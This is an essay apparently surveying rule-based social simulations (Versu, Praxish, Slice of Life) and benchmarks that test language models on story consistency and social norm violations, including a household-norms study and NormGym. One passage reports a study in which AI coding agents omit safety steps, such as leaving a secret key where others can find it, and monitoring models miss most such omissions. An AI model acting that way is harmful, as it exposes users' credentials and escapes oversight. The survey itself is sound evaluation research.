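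A rude remark that annoys one gentleman scores 20 − 50 = −30, so Brown keeps quiet. A rude remark that annoys three of them scores 60 − 50 = 10, so he says it. Either remark would leave a violation mark because it is rude, whatever its score.

The part of the program that manages the story sometimes lowers Brown's desire to respect norms so that he behaves more outrageously. If the penalty fell from 50 to 10, the first remark would score 10 and he would make that one as well. His behaviour would change while the norm stayed the same. If the only record were a total, as with Naomi's refusal in *Prom Week*, a tester couldn't tell whether the norm had changed or only Brown's desire to respect it.

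Marks are also less sensitive to tuning. Versu has more than 300 desires, and Evans and Short found it difficult and time-consuming to adjust them until characters behaved well. Each adjustment could change the correct answer to a question about what Brown will do next, but would not change whether an action breaks a norm.

However, marking violations doesn't settle what to do when norms conflict. In *The Logical Form of Status-Function Declarations*, Evans (2009) had criticised the idea that people decide by weighing their desires, and preferred an account in which they reason about which norm applies. Versu's characters nevertheless decide by weighing their desires. Suppose that Ruth asks Daniel directly about the wine, and his only options on the menu are an insult and silence. An insult breaks the norm of politeness about food and drink, and silence breaks the norm of answering when spoken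 to. The program would choose whichever goes less against his desires and mark it as a violation, without determining which norm should have taken priority.

Blass and Horswill identify the handling of exceptions to norms as a gap in Versu and earlier systems. In their example, people shouldn't touch strangers, but they should help a stranger who falls down in the street, unless the stranger has bodyguards. For their own game, they wrote rules with explicit exceptions, such as a rule that using someone else's belongings is rude unless you have permission or would otherwise die.

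In a test of these rules, a character visited a friend. When the friend told her to make herself at home, she used whatever she needed. When he told her not to touch anything, she wandered around doing almost nothing until she was close to dying of hunger, thirst or lack of sleep. She then ate, drank and slept, but never watched television.

However, their program blocks any action it classifies as rude, so characters never break a norm without an excuse. Versu allows violations but has no general way to rank norms. An answer key for dinner-party manners would need both violations and a ranking of norms.

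### Replaying the evening

Versu came with an inspector, a tool that lets authors search the social state while a story is running. They can list everyone Brown has annoyed, find out why an action is unavailable, or see what is making a fact true. The inspector also shows how each action scored and why. A tester could use it to check a language model's reason for an answer as well as the answer itself.

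A character's reasons can be hard to guess. In one early test, a doctor was rude to Evans's character, although they had never spoken before. After a lot of debugging, Evans found that his character had been mean to the butler, who had gossiped about it in the kitchen. Someone who saw only the conversation with the doctor could not have worked this out. A fair test of a language model would need to include the earlier events in the prompt, and the record shows which ones.

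A playback tool saves the player's choices so that an author can reproduce a game exactly. Evans and Short therefore had to keep the simulation deterministic, meaning that the same starting point and the same choices always lead to the same result. A tester could replay Ruth's dinner up to the toast, have Daniel praise the wine instead of insulting it, and attribute any difference between the two evenings to that choice. If characters acted partly at random, the tester would need many runs to be confident that the choice caused the difference, and someone checking the answer key later might get a different result.

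But the program can consistently repeat a mistake in its rules. Reed describes a test game in which Lucy exchanged a look with a footman over a chafing dish, slipped away with him during a murder investigation, and became secretly engaged to him. Short had not intended this to be possible, and wrote afterwards that romances with servants would need special rules. Before that correction, a tester who asked whether Lucy could get engaged to the footman would have received a clear yes. Versu also had a tool that ran hundreds of games at once, with the computer playing every character, to find anomalies. Anyone building an answer key would want a similar tool.

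### What Versu doesn't record

All the characters share one description of the world, mainly to save memory, so Versu cannot fully represent misunderstandings. Authors can give characters separate beliefs about particular matters, such as whether Frank Quinn loves Lucy. Versu could therefore record exactly which guests know that Ruth made the wine, if the author had prepared for it. But it cannot represent what Ines thinks Daniel knows, because characters cannot have beliefs about other characters' beliefs.

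The characters also share one understanding of each practice. Ines and Ruth can disagree about whether Daniel is a good guest, but not about the norms of the dinner. Real guests often disagree about those norms, especially if they grew up with different table manners.

Some norms never appear as violations because Versu enforces them by removing options. Short explains in *Versu and Jane Austen* that servants lose access to many practices and cannot visibly react to their employers' behaviour. Women controlled by the computer cannot challenge each other to duels, although a woman controlled by the player can. A list of every violation mark in Versu would therefore leave out some of the strictest rules of its society.

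Versu omits other rules of the period altogether. The team chose Austen because her characters follow precise manners that modern readers roughly know, and took material from her novels and letters. In Austen, how people address each other depends on how close they are, but players found this confusing, so the team relaxed the rule. A language model that objected to an overly familiar first name could therefore contradict Versu's rules while correctly applying Austen's.

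As with *Prom Week*, there is little evidence on whether players would agree with the rules. Evans and Short ran no controlled experiments and cite good reviews and app-store ratings instead.

### The loss of Versu and its partial reconstruction

Linden Lab cancelled Versu in early 2014, soon after a new chief executive took over, and refused to sell the code back to its creators. Short negotiated a separate release for *Blood & Laurels*, a novel-length story set in ancient Rome, but nobody could update it for newer versions of the iPad's software. According to Reed, since 2015 all the Versu games have been playable only on a few old iPads that have never been updated.

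Dameris, Hernandez Roman and Kreminski (2023), in *Praxish*, rebuilt the Praxis language from published papers, slides and blog posts, after playing *Blood & Laurels* on an iPad. Their version, Praxish, is free and open source and runs in a web browser. It has the logical database, the social practices and characters who compare the immediate results of their options. It does not yet support numerical comparisons or conditions about everyone in a group, such as "every guest has a glass". It also lacks Versu's stories and its library of Regency manners.

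Two small demonstrations come with it, both set in a bar. In one, computer-controlled characters greet each other, order drinks, choose songs on a jukebox and play noughts and crosses, while the program prints a log of their actions. In the other, the user creates several characters and chooses all their actions. Characters can become angry for various reasons, and those who do can start a fight. The release notes, *AIIDE 2023 Artifact* (mkremins, 2023), give the few commands needed to run both on an ordinary computer.

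Neither demonstration includes the Quinns' supper, so a tester who wanted violation marks would have to write the dinner and its norms. Praxish supports this, since an action can add any sentence to the database and open a new practice in which the other characters can react. The writing need not take long, because each demonstration uses only a few hundred lines to define its practices and characters, and by the end of the project the team could write several complex practices in a day.

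The tester would also have to make runs repeatable. When two actions tie for the highest score, Praxish picks one at random, so reloading the first demonstration produces a different sequence of events at the bar. Either replacing the random choice with a fixed order or saving every character's actions along with the answer key would solve this.

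## Slice of Life: a language model speaks for a rule-based simulation

Human writers wrote the dialogue for *Prom Week* and Versu, but a language model writes it for *Slice of Life*, a game set in a pizzeria. Hand-written rules still decide what each character does. For example, employees are more inclined to be rude to customers during a break. The program therefore records what a line should mean socially before the model writes it.

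The player is a greedy pizzeria owner whose spirit can possess the people around him. He starts conversations and picks replies as the character he possesses, and he gains access to other characters by meeting goals attached to them. For example, he can get closer to possessing Keith by getting one of Keith's coworkers to respect him very highly. The game was still in development when Treanor and colleagues described it in 2025.

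### Fewer than 200 rules

The game runs on Ensemble with Social Practices, an engine that Treanor, McCoy and Sullivan created by adding social practices to Ensemble (*A Framework for Playable Social Dialogue*, 2016).

Authors first list the kinds of fact the program can record. *Slice of Life* keeps this list short, partly because its designers suspected that *Prom Week*'s long list had made that game harder to write and play. Each character has a score from 0 to 10 for friendship, attraction and respect towards each of the others, and every score starts at 4.

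The social record lists social facts in chronological order. To check whether something is true, the program looks up the most recent entry, or uses a default if there isn't one. It can also search a limited period, such as whether Olivia has been rude to Keith in the past four steps. The defaults could lead a language model to answer wrongly. If two characters have never met, a sensible person would say that nobody knows how much one respects the other, but the program returns the default value of 4.

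A social practice in this engine is a conversation between two characters who strictly take turns. At each stage, the speaker chooses an action, and the author has given each action one of four intents: to be kind, to be rude, to flirt or to impress. Each intent has its own set of weighted rules. *Slice of Life* has fewer than 200 rules in total, compared with thousands in *Prom Week*, so a tester could fit them all into a prompt, and a patient person could check an answer by hand.

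Actions with the same intent can have the same volition score. Authors can separate them with a fixed bonus or an extra rule, and if two actions still tie, the program picks the first on the list. The simulation is therefore deterministic, like Versu's, although the language model may word the lines differently each time.

### What the model receives

The designers turned to a language model after trying twice to write the dialogue by hand. Characters can reach the same reply by different routes, and a good line depends on the route. If each speaker had five options at every turn, the fifth line of a conversation could follow any of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 exchanges. The team built a tool for writing a separate line for each route, but gave up because there were too many routes. They then wrote one all-purpose line per action, which hid the social detail that players were supposed to reason about.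 In *Prototyping Slice of Life*, Treanor, Samuel and Nelson (2024) argue that the simulation needs a language model because of this problem, rather than for novelty or cost.

For each line, the program sends the model several paragraphs of plain English, which it assembles from templates. In one published example, Edward is talking about pizza with Simon, a member of his family. (This is not the Simon of *Prom Week*.) The prompt includes:

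- where they are, what they have done together before, and what they have said so far, with the intent of each line;
- Edward's intent, which is to be kind;
- the rules that made him kind, such as that family members are kind to one another and that loyal people are kind;
- his action, which is to agree and add a fact about pizza;
- the effects of the action, which raise each man's friendship score for the other by one point;
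- requests about style.

Some of the style requests conflict. Edward's manner of speaking is "formal", but a later sentence asks for an informal line.

The model returns a single line, which cannot change the social record. If the rules have made Claire rude and the model writes something charming for her, the program still applies the effects of rudeness.

However, later prompts include the model's earlier lines and its summaries of past conversations. In one exchange, Keith claims that a medieval jester was the first to put pineapple on pizza. Two lines later, he complains that Olivia has wounded his "jester's heart". The prompt for Edward's line contains a summary in which Edward challenges Simon to a video game and Keith accepts, which is probably a mistake. Errors like these don't change the answer key, but they could confuse a model that has to read the dialogue.

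### One conversation with three prompts

To see how much the prompt matters, Treanor and colleagues generated the same conversation three times. Claire, an employee on her break, makes small talk with Simon, who is somewhat attracted to her. The intents are the same each time: she is kind, he tries to impress her, she is rude, he is kind, and she is rude again.

The first prompt contained little more than the setting, the names, the conversation so far and a request for the next line. The model wrote Claire as polite throughout. She ended by telling Simon it was good to see him and that they might do this again.

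The second prompt added the state, including each line's intent, the rules behind it and its effects. This time Claire said she had "somewhere better to be" and later told Simon to leave her alone. The designers found no invented facts in this version.

The third prompt added each character's style of speech and a request for conversational lines that reflected the characters' reasons. Claire was still curt, but she mentioned that it was Tuesday, and Simon praised the weather. The model invented both details, and the game does not keep track of weekdays. Simon also asked Claire whether she came there often, although she works there.

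This is a single illustrative path with Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old Google model, not a measurement. Another run of the third prompt might not have mentioned Tuesday. The designers call it a preliminary case study and were still developing a formal evaluation. Repeating it exactly would be difficult because Google had planned to end support for that model version on 9 April 2025, six days before the conference where they presented the paper.

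The first prompt left out Claire's intent, so the model had no way of knowing that she was being rude, and the result doesn't show that it misunderstood her. The second prompt supplied the word "rude", the reasons for it and a sample of what she might say, all together. A prompt with only the intent would have helped to show whether the rest of the state made any difference. It may not have made much, since *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025), a study of prompts for game characters, found that more complex prompts did not consistently give players a better experience.

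### An intent for every line

A tester could still build two tests from this arrangement, because the program has the intent of each line before the line is written. In a reading test, a model would see the conversation without the intents and choose which of the four each line expresses. In a writing test, the model would receive the state and write a line, and people would try to identify its intent.

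But a line may fail to convey its intent. Claire's friendly goodbye in the first version has the intent "rude", so a model that called it kind would be right but marked wrong. People would have to check the lines before using them in a reading test. The four intents also overlap. In the second version, Simon tries to *impress* Claire by telling her his day improved when he saw her, which most readers would call flirting.

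Effects also give exact answers, though some are surprising. The designers report that after Olivia is rude to Keith, Olivia's friendship towards Keith falls by one point. Most people would expect Keith to like Olivia less, so a fair test would have to state the effects or let the model learn them from examples.

An author attached the intent to the action by hand, as with the labels on *Prom Week*'s past events, so the program determines only whether Claire wants to be rude.

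### Stories that have to keep their promises

Few games with language-model characters offer anything like this answer key. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers and found no shared benchmarks for coherent dialogue. Only 12 of the papers fully met the review's standard for giving enough technical detail to understand or reproduce the system.

Some systems also keep their state as text, as Generative Agents does. Gershman (2026), in *Classic AI as Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents*, simulates encounters such as restaurant lunches and hotel check-ins. A language model interprets the characters' roles and obligations, decides whether their actions succeed and tracks the results. This is more flexible than a fixed list of actions, but a tester has no independent record to compare with the model's decisions.

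In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) try to give free-form stories such a record. Their benchmark, NCP-Bench, uses the plots of 100 films. Each film has starting facts, an ordered list of plot steps and commitments, which are fixed rules about how the story may develop. A commitment can require something to stay true (the player remains undercover until exposed), set an order (the alliance comes before the betrayal) or name a goal (the player obtains the evidence). On average, a film has about 17 facts, 15 plot steps and 12 commitments.

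The model under test narrates the story. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays one of the characters and tries to derail the plot, for example by accusing someone before there is any evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also the auditor, which checks after each reply whether the narrator has contradicted a fact, broken a commitment or ignored what the player did. If a second check confirms the problem, the story ends. Otherwise the auditor updates the facts and the story continues, for up to 100 turns.

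| Narrator | Average turns | Share of plot steps reached | Stories with a factual contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% |

GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42 of its 100 stories were still going after 20 turns. It also covered the smallest share of the plot, so some of its lead may come from narrating fewer events, which leaves less to contradict. Labs have since released stronger models, which may do better.

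The task is at least possible for a person. One of the researchers narrated *Iron Man* against the same kind of hostile player and finished the story in 19 turns without a contradiction, while five of the six models failed on that film within four turns. But this was a single film, and the narrator had helped design the benchmark.

Hostile players explain only part of the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini's stories lasted 46 turns on average with a cooperative player and 22 with a hostile one, but the share containing a factual contradiction fell only from 60% to 56%. A system that gave the same model an organised memory broke commitments in 4% of stories, down from 26%, but ignored the player's actions in 38%, up from 13%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the memory summaries lost the details of what players had done.

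NCP-Bench tests memory for the social state more than understanding of norms. In one *Zombieland* story, two men had not yet met according to the record, but the narrator described them as having driven together for days. This is an error about a social relationship, but a commitment is a promise about the plot, and no character disapproves when the narrator breaks one.

### When a language model does the checking

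Ma and colleagues fix the commitments in advance but use a language model to check whether the narrator has broken them. The model also adds new facts to the record, so a mistake in one turn can become part of the ground truth for the next.

Three models audited GPT-4o-mini as a test of how much the choice of auditor matters. They found broken commitments in 26%, 32% and 41% of stories. Two of them passed five stories each as free of conflict, and the strictest passed none. Human experts reviewed 100 of the final results and disputed only four, which suggests that false alarms are rare. The review is weaker evidence about contradictions that the auditor missed earlier in a story.

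Some verdicts also depend on taste. In an *Alien* story, the record placed Dallas, the ship's captain, on the bridge. The narrator then revealed him standing in a doorway and noted that he was not on the bridge. Ma and colleagues count this as a contradiction because nothing explained how he got there, but in a horror story it could be a deliberate scare. In Versu, Dallas could have moved only through an action, which the program would have recorded.

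A program can do the checking if the narrator reports its state in a fixed format. *RPGBENCH* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had models run text games whose rules changed numbers such as a character's level of trust. In every round, the model listed the events, told the story and gave the new numbers. A program then checked whether the events were possible and the numbers correct. The best model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, made no errors in 76.5% of rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in only 11.3%, although a model judge rated its stories the most interesting. These models are now old, but the results show that a model can tell a story well while keeping poor records.

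The program checks only the numbers, so it finds no error if trust correctly falls from 6 to 4 while the narrator describes two friends embracing. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the stories against facts about the main character. Its scores barely correlated with people's (0.13, compared with 0.71 between human raters), though the people gave an overall rating while GPT-4o checked each fact separately.

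In *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*, Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026) calculate scores from a record of facts instead of using a judge. In their version of *Little Red Riding Hood*, the player is the hunter, and a program applies the preconditions and effects of each action. They compared three ways of managing the story, running 100 sessions of each with GPT-5 mini as the player. The story can reach a dead end if the hunter kills the wolf too early. Adding a method for repairing such dead ends raised the share of completed stories from 52% to 80%.

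The program calculates that figure exactly, but people did not write all the rules. When the player tries something the author hadn't planned for, a language model can create a new action, including its preconditions and effects. If Ruth's dinner worked this way and Daniel insulted the wine in a new way, the model would determine whether the insult gave offence.

Other benchmarks from 2026 rely more heavily on model judges. *NARRA-GYM for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps a structured record of each story's goals, clues and tensions, but scores nine models with a model judge and human ratings. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, with 2,000 writing tasks and 19 types of contradiction, including "Social Norms Violations". Its checker is also a language model, which, according to *ConWriter* (2026), picks out passages that might conflict,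 pairs them up and reports the errors with quotations. The checker therefore has to work out a story's norms from the story itself.

Model judges also undercount contradictions in long stories. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that in stories of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions a judge finds grows far more slowly than the story's length, because the judge cannot list them all.

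*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models know when a player in a tabletop horror game must roll dice. Experienced human referees checked the rulings used as correct answers. The researchers left out skills such as persuasion and intimidation because referees differ too much on how these attempts turn out. A tester using *Slice of Life* could include such actions, since its hand-written rules already specify what happens when Olivia tries to impress Keith.

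## Detecting broken household norms in generated stories

Researchers on normative multi-agent systems study how software agents can represent norms, notice violations and respond to them. A multi-agent system is a group of programs that act in a shared environment, such as robots in an office building. The field traditionally writes its norms as explicit rules, much as in Versu. A 2024 study from this field by He and colleagues tested whether a language model could notice violations of norms written in plain English, using generated stories about a family at home.

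### How a program notices a violation

An obligation requires an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a permission allows one without requiring it. Most norms apply only under some condition. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) writes each norm as a type, a condition and an action. In its example, robots must not move into an office while someone is in it.

One of the household norms has the same form. In words, it is "You should not enter an occupied bathroom." As a conditional rule, it could be:

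```
IF   X enters the bathroom
AND  someone else is in the bathroom
THEN X has broken the norm
```

A monitor is a program that checks a stream of events against such rules. For this rule, it keeps a list of who is in the bathroom and updates the list whenever someone enters or leaves. If Emily enters while Peter is inside, the monitor records a violation by Emily, but if Peter leaves before she enters, it records nothing.

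The designers also choose the consequences of a violation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) contrasts sanctioning with regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, as a lock on the bathroom door would. In large systems, a separate monitor can require a lot of resources, so *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) proposes incentives for the agents to monitor one another.

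Obligations are harder to monitor than prohibitions. A single event can break a prohibition, but an obligation is broken when something doesn't happen, so the monitor needs a limit on how long to wait. If a rule requires only that someone eventually answer a ringing phone, no finite record can prove a violation, because someone might still answer. Designers therefore often add deadlines. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (2017), an agent that detects an earthquake must block the main road within five units of time.

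### Eighty stories about one family

He et al. generated their stories with a grammar that other researchers had designed to test theory of mind. The grammar is a set of building blocks that a program assembles into sequences of events. Each story has one to four tasks, in which characters enter and leave rooms or move objects. The set contains 80 stories, 20 for each number of tasks, and each story has 6 to 30 events.

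The original grammar finished one character's actions before starting another's. The new version mixes the characters' actions together, so a reader must keep track of several people at once. It also adds distractions at random: the phone rings, the kettle whistles or the cat meows.

The family consists of Emily, Peter, five-year-old Alexander and seven-year-old Ann. Their ten norms are five obligations and five prohibitions. Six apply to everyone, and four depend on a person's role, such as the norm against disturbing the father in his study.

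Llama 2 7B, Mixtral (both open models) and GPT-4 received the norms and one story at a time. For each norm, they had to say that it was violated, that it wasn't, or that this couldn't be determined, and give a reason. Three people per story answered the same questions, and their majority vote became the answer key.

GPT-4 matched the key on 86% of the judgements, Mixtral on 81% and Llama 2 on 58%. GPT-4 scored about 90% on prohibitions and 82% on obligations. The researchers suggest that prohibitions may be more common in the models' training text. The gap could also arise partly because it is hard to notice that something has *not* happened.

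### What 86% accuracy hides

Checking 80 stories against ten norms takes 800 judgements. The published error rates imply that the raters saw a violation in about 164 of them. A program that always answered "no violation" would have been right 79.5% of the time. The counts in this table also follow from the published rates.

| | Violations caught (of 164) | False alarms (of 636) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
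| Always "no violation" | 0 | 0 | 79.5% |
| Llama 2 | 31 | 202 | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 25 | 86% |

GPT-4 missed 84 of the 164 violations, or 51%. Its accuracy was still high because it was right about 96% of the non-violations, and there were almost four times as many of those. With equal numbers of violations and non-violations and the same error rates, its accuracy would have been about 72%. Mixtral barely beat the program that always answers "no violation", and Llama 2 did much worse than that program.

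Recall and precision describe GPT-4's performance better. It caught 49% of the real violations (recall), and about 76% of the violations it flagged were real (precision). Newer work such as *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) reports both figures for violations.

GPT-4 may have been more cautious than the table suggests. It often answered that a violation could not be determined, which the raters never did, and the researchers counted this answer as "no violation". Some of the 84 misses, and some of the answers counted as correct, may therefore have been answers of this kind.

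### A vote on events that a program generated

The answer key came from votes, but a monitor could have applied the bathroom rule exactly because a program had generated every event. The paper leaves a comparison with logic-based methods to future work.

The nine raters were computer science students and recent graduates. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because violations were rare, two raters would have agreed about two-thirds of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.68 means they agreed about 90% of the time, assuming that individual raters reported violations about as often as the majority did.

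On the same assumption, about 15% of the answers, or roughly 120 judgements, came from a 2–1 vote. GPT-4 disagreed with the key on only 109 judgements, and in some of those, one of the three raters may have agreed with GPT-4.

People can settle questions that the events leave open, such as whether walking into the study counts as disturbing Peter. But a vote can conceal problems with a story. In the printed example, Emily moves a tomato to a white crate. Twelve lines later, the story says the tomato is in the green refrigerator, although nobody has moved it back. The same thing happens with a fork and a clock. These sentences probably describe the objects' starting locations and were misplaced when the program mixed the characters' actions together.

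The phone also rings twice in this story, and nobody answers. Under the norm, the person closest to the phone must pick it up. The whole family starts in the living room, where the phone is, and only Ann, who is seven, never leaves, so the duty seems to fall on her. Under the prompt's rules, anything the story doesn't mention did not happen, so on a literal reading Ann broke the norm twice. If the grammar has no action for answering a phone, every ring in every story is a violation.

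A program would apply that literal reading every time. Raters might excuse Ann because of her age, or assume that someone picked up.

### Which of the ten norms a program could decide

A program could tell from the record of events whether six of the norms were broken, once an author had settled a few definitions. Checking the other four would require facts that the stories don't contain.

The table includes GPT-4's accuracy on each norm. The published results seem to number some norms differently from the published list, and the table corrects for this. The citric-acid norm is sixth in the list, but the averages for role-based norms and prohibitions match the individual scores only if it comes last in the results.

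| Norm | GPT-4's accuracy | What a program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Don't enter an occupied bathroom | 100% | Who is in the room |
| Wait until the staircase is free | 96% | Who is on the stairs |
| Supervise children in the workshop | 96% | Whether an adult's presence is enough |
| Knock before entering the couple's bedroom | 94% | A record of knocks, and whether the couple must knock too |
| Don't disturb the father in his study | 94% | Whether entering counts as disturbing |
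| Children stay out of crawl spaces | 93% | Which places are crawl spaces |
| Keep sharp objects out of children's reach | 88% | Which objects are sharp, and what a child can reach |
| No fruit or vegetables containing citric acid | 71% | What each food contains |
| The person closest to the phone answers it | 70% | A floor plan and a record of answered calls |
| Keep fruit and vegetables, except bananas, in the refrigerator | 63% | Which foods count as fruit or vegetables |

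GPT-4 averaged 95% on the first six norms and 73% on the last four, which account for 87 of its 109 disagreements with the key. It therefore had trouble mostly with the norms about food, sharp objects and the phone, and seldom with those about who was in which room. But the raters may have found few violations of the first six norms, in which case answering "no violation" every time would also have scored well. The paper doesn't report how many violations each norm had.

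Missing facts can distort a model's score on the citric-acid norm. One story contains a beetroot, and the researchers doubt that a language model would know whether beetroot contains citric acid. A model that understood the norm perfectly could still answer wrongly because it lacked this fact.

The prompt also states that no norm is violated when the story begins. But tomatoes contain citric acid, so a tomato in the house from the start already breaks the norm. A model that accepts this statement could reasonably conclude that tomatoes are allowed.

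A tester could fix most of these problems by adding a few facts to the prompt, such as a floor plan and a list of foods that contain citric acid. The program that computes the answer key could use the same plan and list.

### Higher scores on short stories and simple rules

The 2024 scores are out of date. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), one of whom had worked on the household study, followed it up with 30 short stories about five familiar norms, such as not littering and keeping one's place in a queue. They asked five models eight questions about each story, including what the norm was, whether someone broke it and whether anyone scolded the offender. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, answered 98.75% correctly, and the weakest model scored 92%.

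These stories are only about 100 words long, and GPT-4o wrote them, which may have given it an advantage. The models had the most trouble with stories in which a bystander punishes the offender and also punishes others for failing to do so. Only five of the 30 stories include this second kind of punishment, so a model that always answered that it didn't happen would be right about 25 stories while missing all five cases.

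Stating the norm makes a large difference, as Li and colleagues found in *NormGym*. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell which object a speaker meant. Someone who asks for "the mug" probably wants a clean one when serving drinks and a dirty one when washing up. GPT-4.1 chose the expected object in 59.6% of 9,000 generated scenes, and in 99.6% when the prompt also listed the norms.

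The lower score in the mug test may partly reflect a debatable answer key. Abrams and colleagues first showed people 120 scenes and kept the 51 in which the expected object won or tied the vote. Even in those scenes, the share of people who chose only that object ranged from 31% to 65%, depending on the norm. Once the prompt lists the norms, the expected answer is much less open to dispute.

Models are also fairly good at the logic of obligation and permission. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o judged 84% of single-step inferences correctly, and 97% after seeing an example of each pattern. It did badly on one of the simplest patterns, inferring that something is permitted because it is obligatory.

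The wording explains some of these errors. One question asks whether "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health." The answer key has yes, because "can choose to" is meant to express permission. GPT-4o answered no, because "can choose to" suggests that the action is optional, and many English speakers would agree. The rule that obligation implies permission is sound, but the sentence expresses it poorly. An answer key computed from rules could contain the same kind of mistake.

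### Complicated rules, long records and missing actions

Real regulations are much harder than the family's norms. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) collected 6,232 questions about US taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. The prompt includes the relevant rules, and each question has a reference program that computes its answer. The researchers kept a program only if it ran and gave the known correct answer.

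The test sets were small and made up of especially difficult questions, so the scores don't represent typical cases. OpenAI's o3 calculated 91% of the baggage fees correctly when it wrote a program after seeing worked examples. The best score on tax calculations was only 44%, also from o3. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, the best score was about 47 out of 100, on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" equally so that a model can't do well by always choosing the more common answer.

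Some of these results depended heavily on the method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 calculated 6% of the baggage fees correctly when it answered directly, but 86% when it saw examples and wrote a program.

The models also failed for different reasons on housing and baggage-fee questions. Among the housing questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. On baggage fees, the models usually chose the right rule and then made a numerical mistake.

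Missing actions remain difficult even for models from 2026. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 records of AI agents doing programming work. In half of them, the agent had omitted at least one necessary safety step. For example, an agent might use a secret key for a legitimate purpose and then leave it where others can find it.

Claude Opus 4.8 reported that something was missing in 93% of the incomplete records but identified only 49% of the missing steps, the highest share of any existing model. No existing model gave a complete and correct list for more than 10% of the incomplete records. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model that screens for unsafe content, never reported a missing step, so it was right only about the complete records.

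This task is harder than checking the family's norms because the models had to work out for themselves which steps were necessary, and it concerns computer security instead of manners. Five leading models found 43% of the missing steps on average when at most four actions followed the point at which the earliest missing step became necessary, and 25% when more than 16 actions followed. The same effect could appear in a story about a long dinner party.

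Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (*Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, 2026) tested the effect of the distance between events separately from social knowledge. They generated random sequences of events and asked models whether each one satisfied a rule, such as one requiring event A to happen and event B to happen later. Half of the sequences satisfied the rule, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models handled this rule well but became less accurate over long distances with more complex rules.

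The researchers also compared two ways of finding violations in the records of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments in text-based simulations. In one, a language model read the record and judged whether it contained violations. In the other, a language model only identified what was true at each step, and a monitor applied the rules. Small models with the monitor did better than the largest models judging alone. Giving the models that judged alone a correct list of what was true at each step did not reliably help them, so their main difficulty was combining events over time.

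The same division of labour would suit the household stories. A language model could decide whether a beetroot contains citric acid or a fork is sharp, while a monitor kept track of who was in the bathroom. For an answer key, a person should check the model's facts, because the monitor would carry any mistake in them into the key.

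## NormGym: learning a hidden, arbitrary norm

The models that read the household stories received a list of norms. A newcomer to a real group seldom gets one and has to work out the norms from what people do and what they object to. NormGym tests whether a language model can do this. It places the model in a small simulated community with a hidden norm, lets it watch and take part, and then checks whether it can reach its goals without breaking the norm.

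A research agenda from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this ability normative competence, defined as being able to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the agenda, also co-wrote *NormGym* and *Reading the Room*, the study in which newcomers had to learn to say "brimble".

### Why the norm is silly

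NormGym uses hidden norms that a model could not know in advance. If the norm were "join the back of the queue", a model could obey it without learning anything, because queues are common in its training text.

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call such norms silly rules. Other people benefit directly when someone obeys an important rule, such as a speed limit, but gain nothing material when someone obeys a silly rule, such as a dress code.

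People can still take a silly rule seriously. Among the Awá of Brazil, men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm, although ethnographers doubt that either improves the arrows. One man makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that copied only the useful steps would make good arrows but break the group's norms.

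Silly rules may also help a group indirectly, by giving members frequent, easily obtained evidence of whether others will enforce the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 whose members had suddenly become unsure whether others would do so. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse, though the advantage of having more depended on enforcement placing little burden on members.

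*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in learning agents that foraged for berries. A taboo on poisonous berries helped the agents. Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry made them learn faster and more reliably to obey taboos and punish violations.

Silly rules are useful for testing because they can differ between groups for no reason. A model cannot work out from what it has read about other cafés whether customers of this one must leave by the left door or the right.

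Some of NormGym's norms are more arbitrary than others. In its queueing norms, only the shape of the queue is arbitrary, and a model has already learned to join at the rear. That prior learning could also mislead a model into predicting a straight queue.

### Fifty norms in ten places

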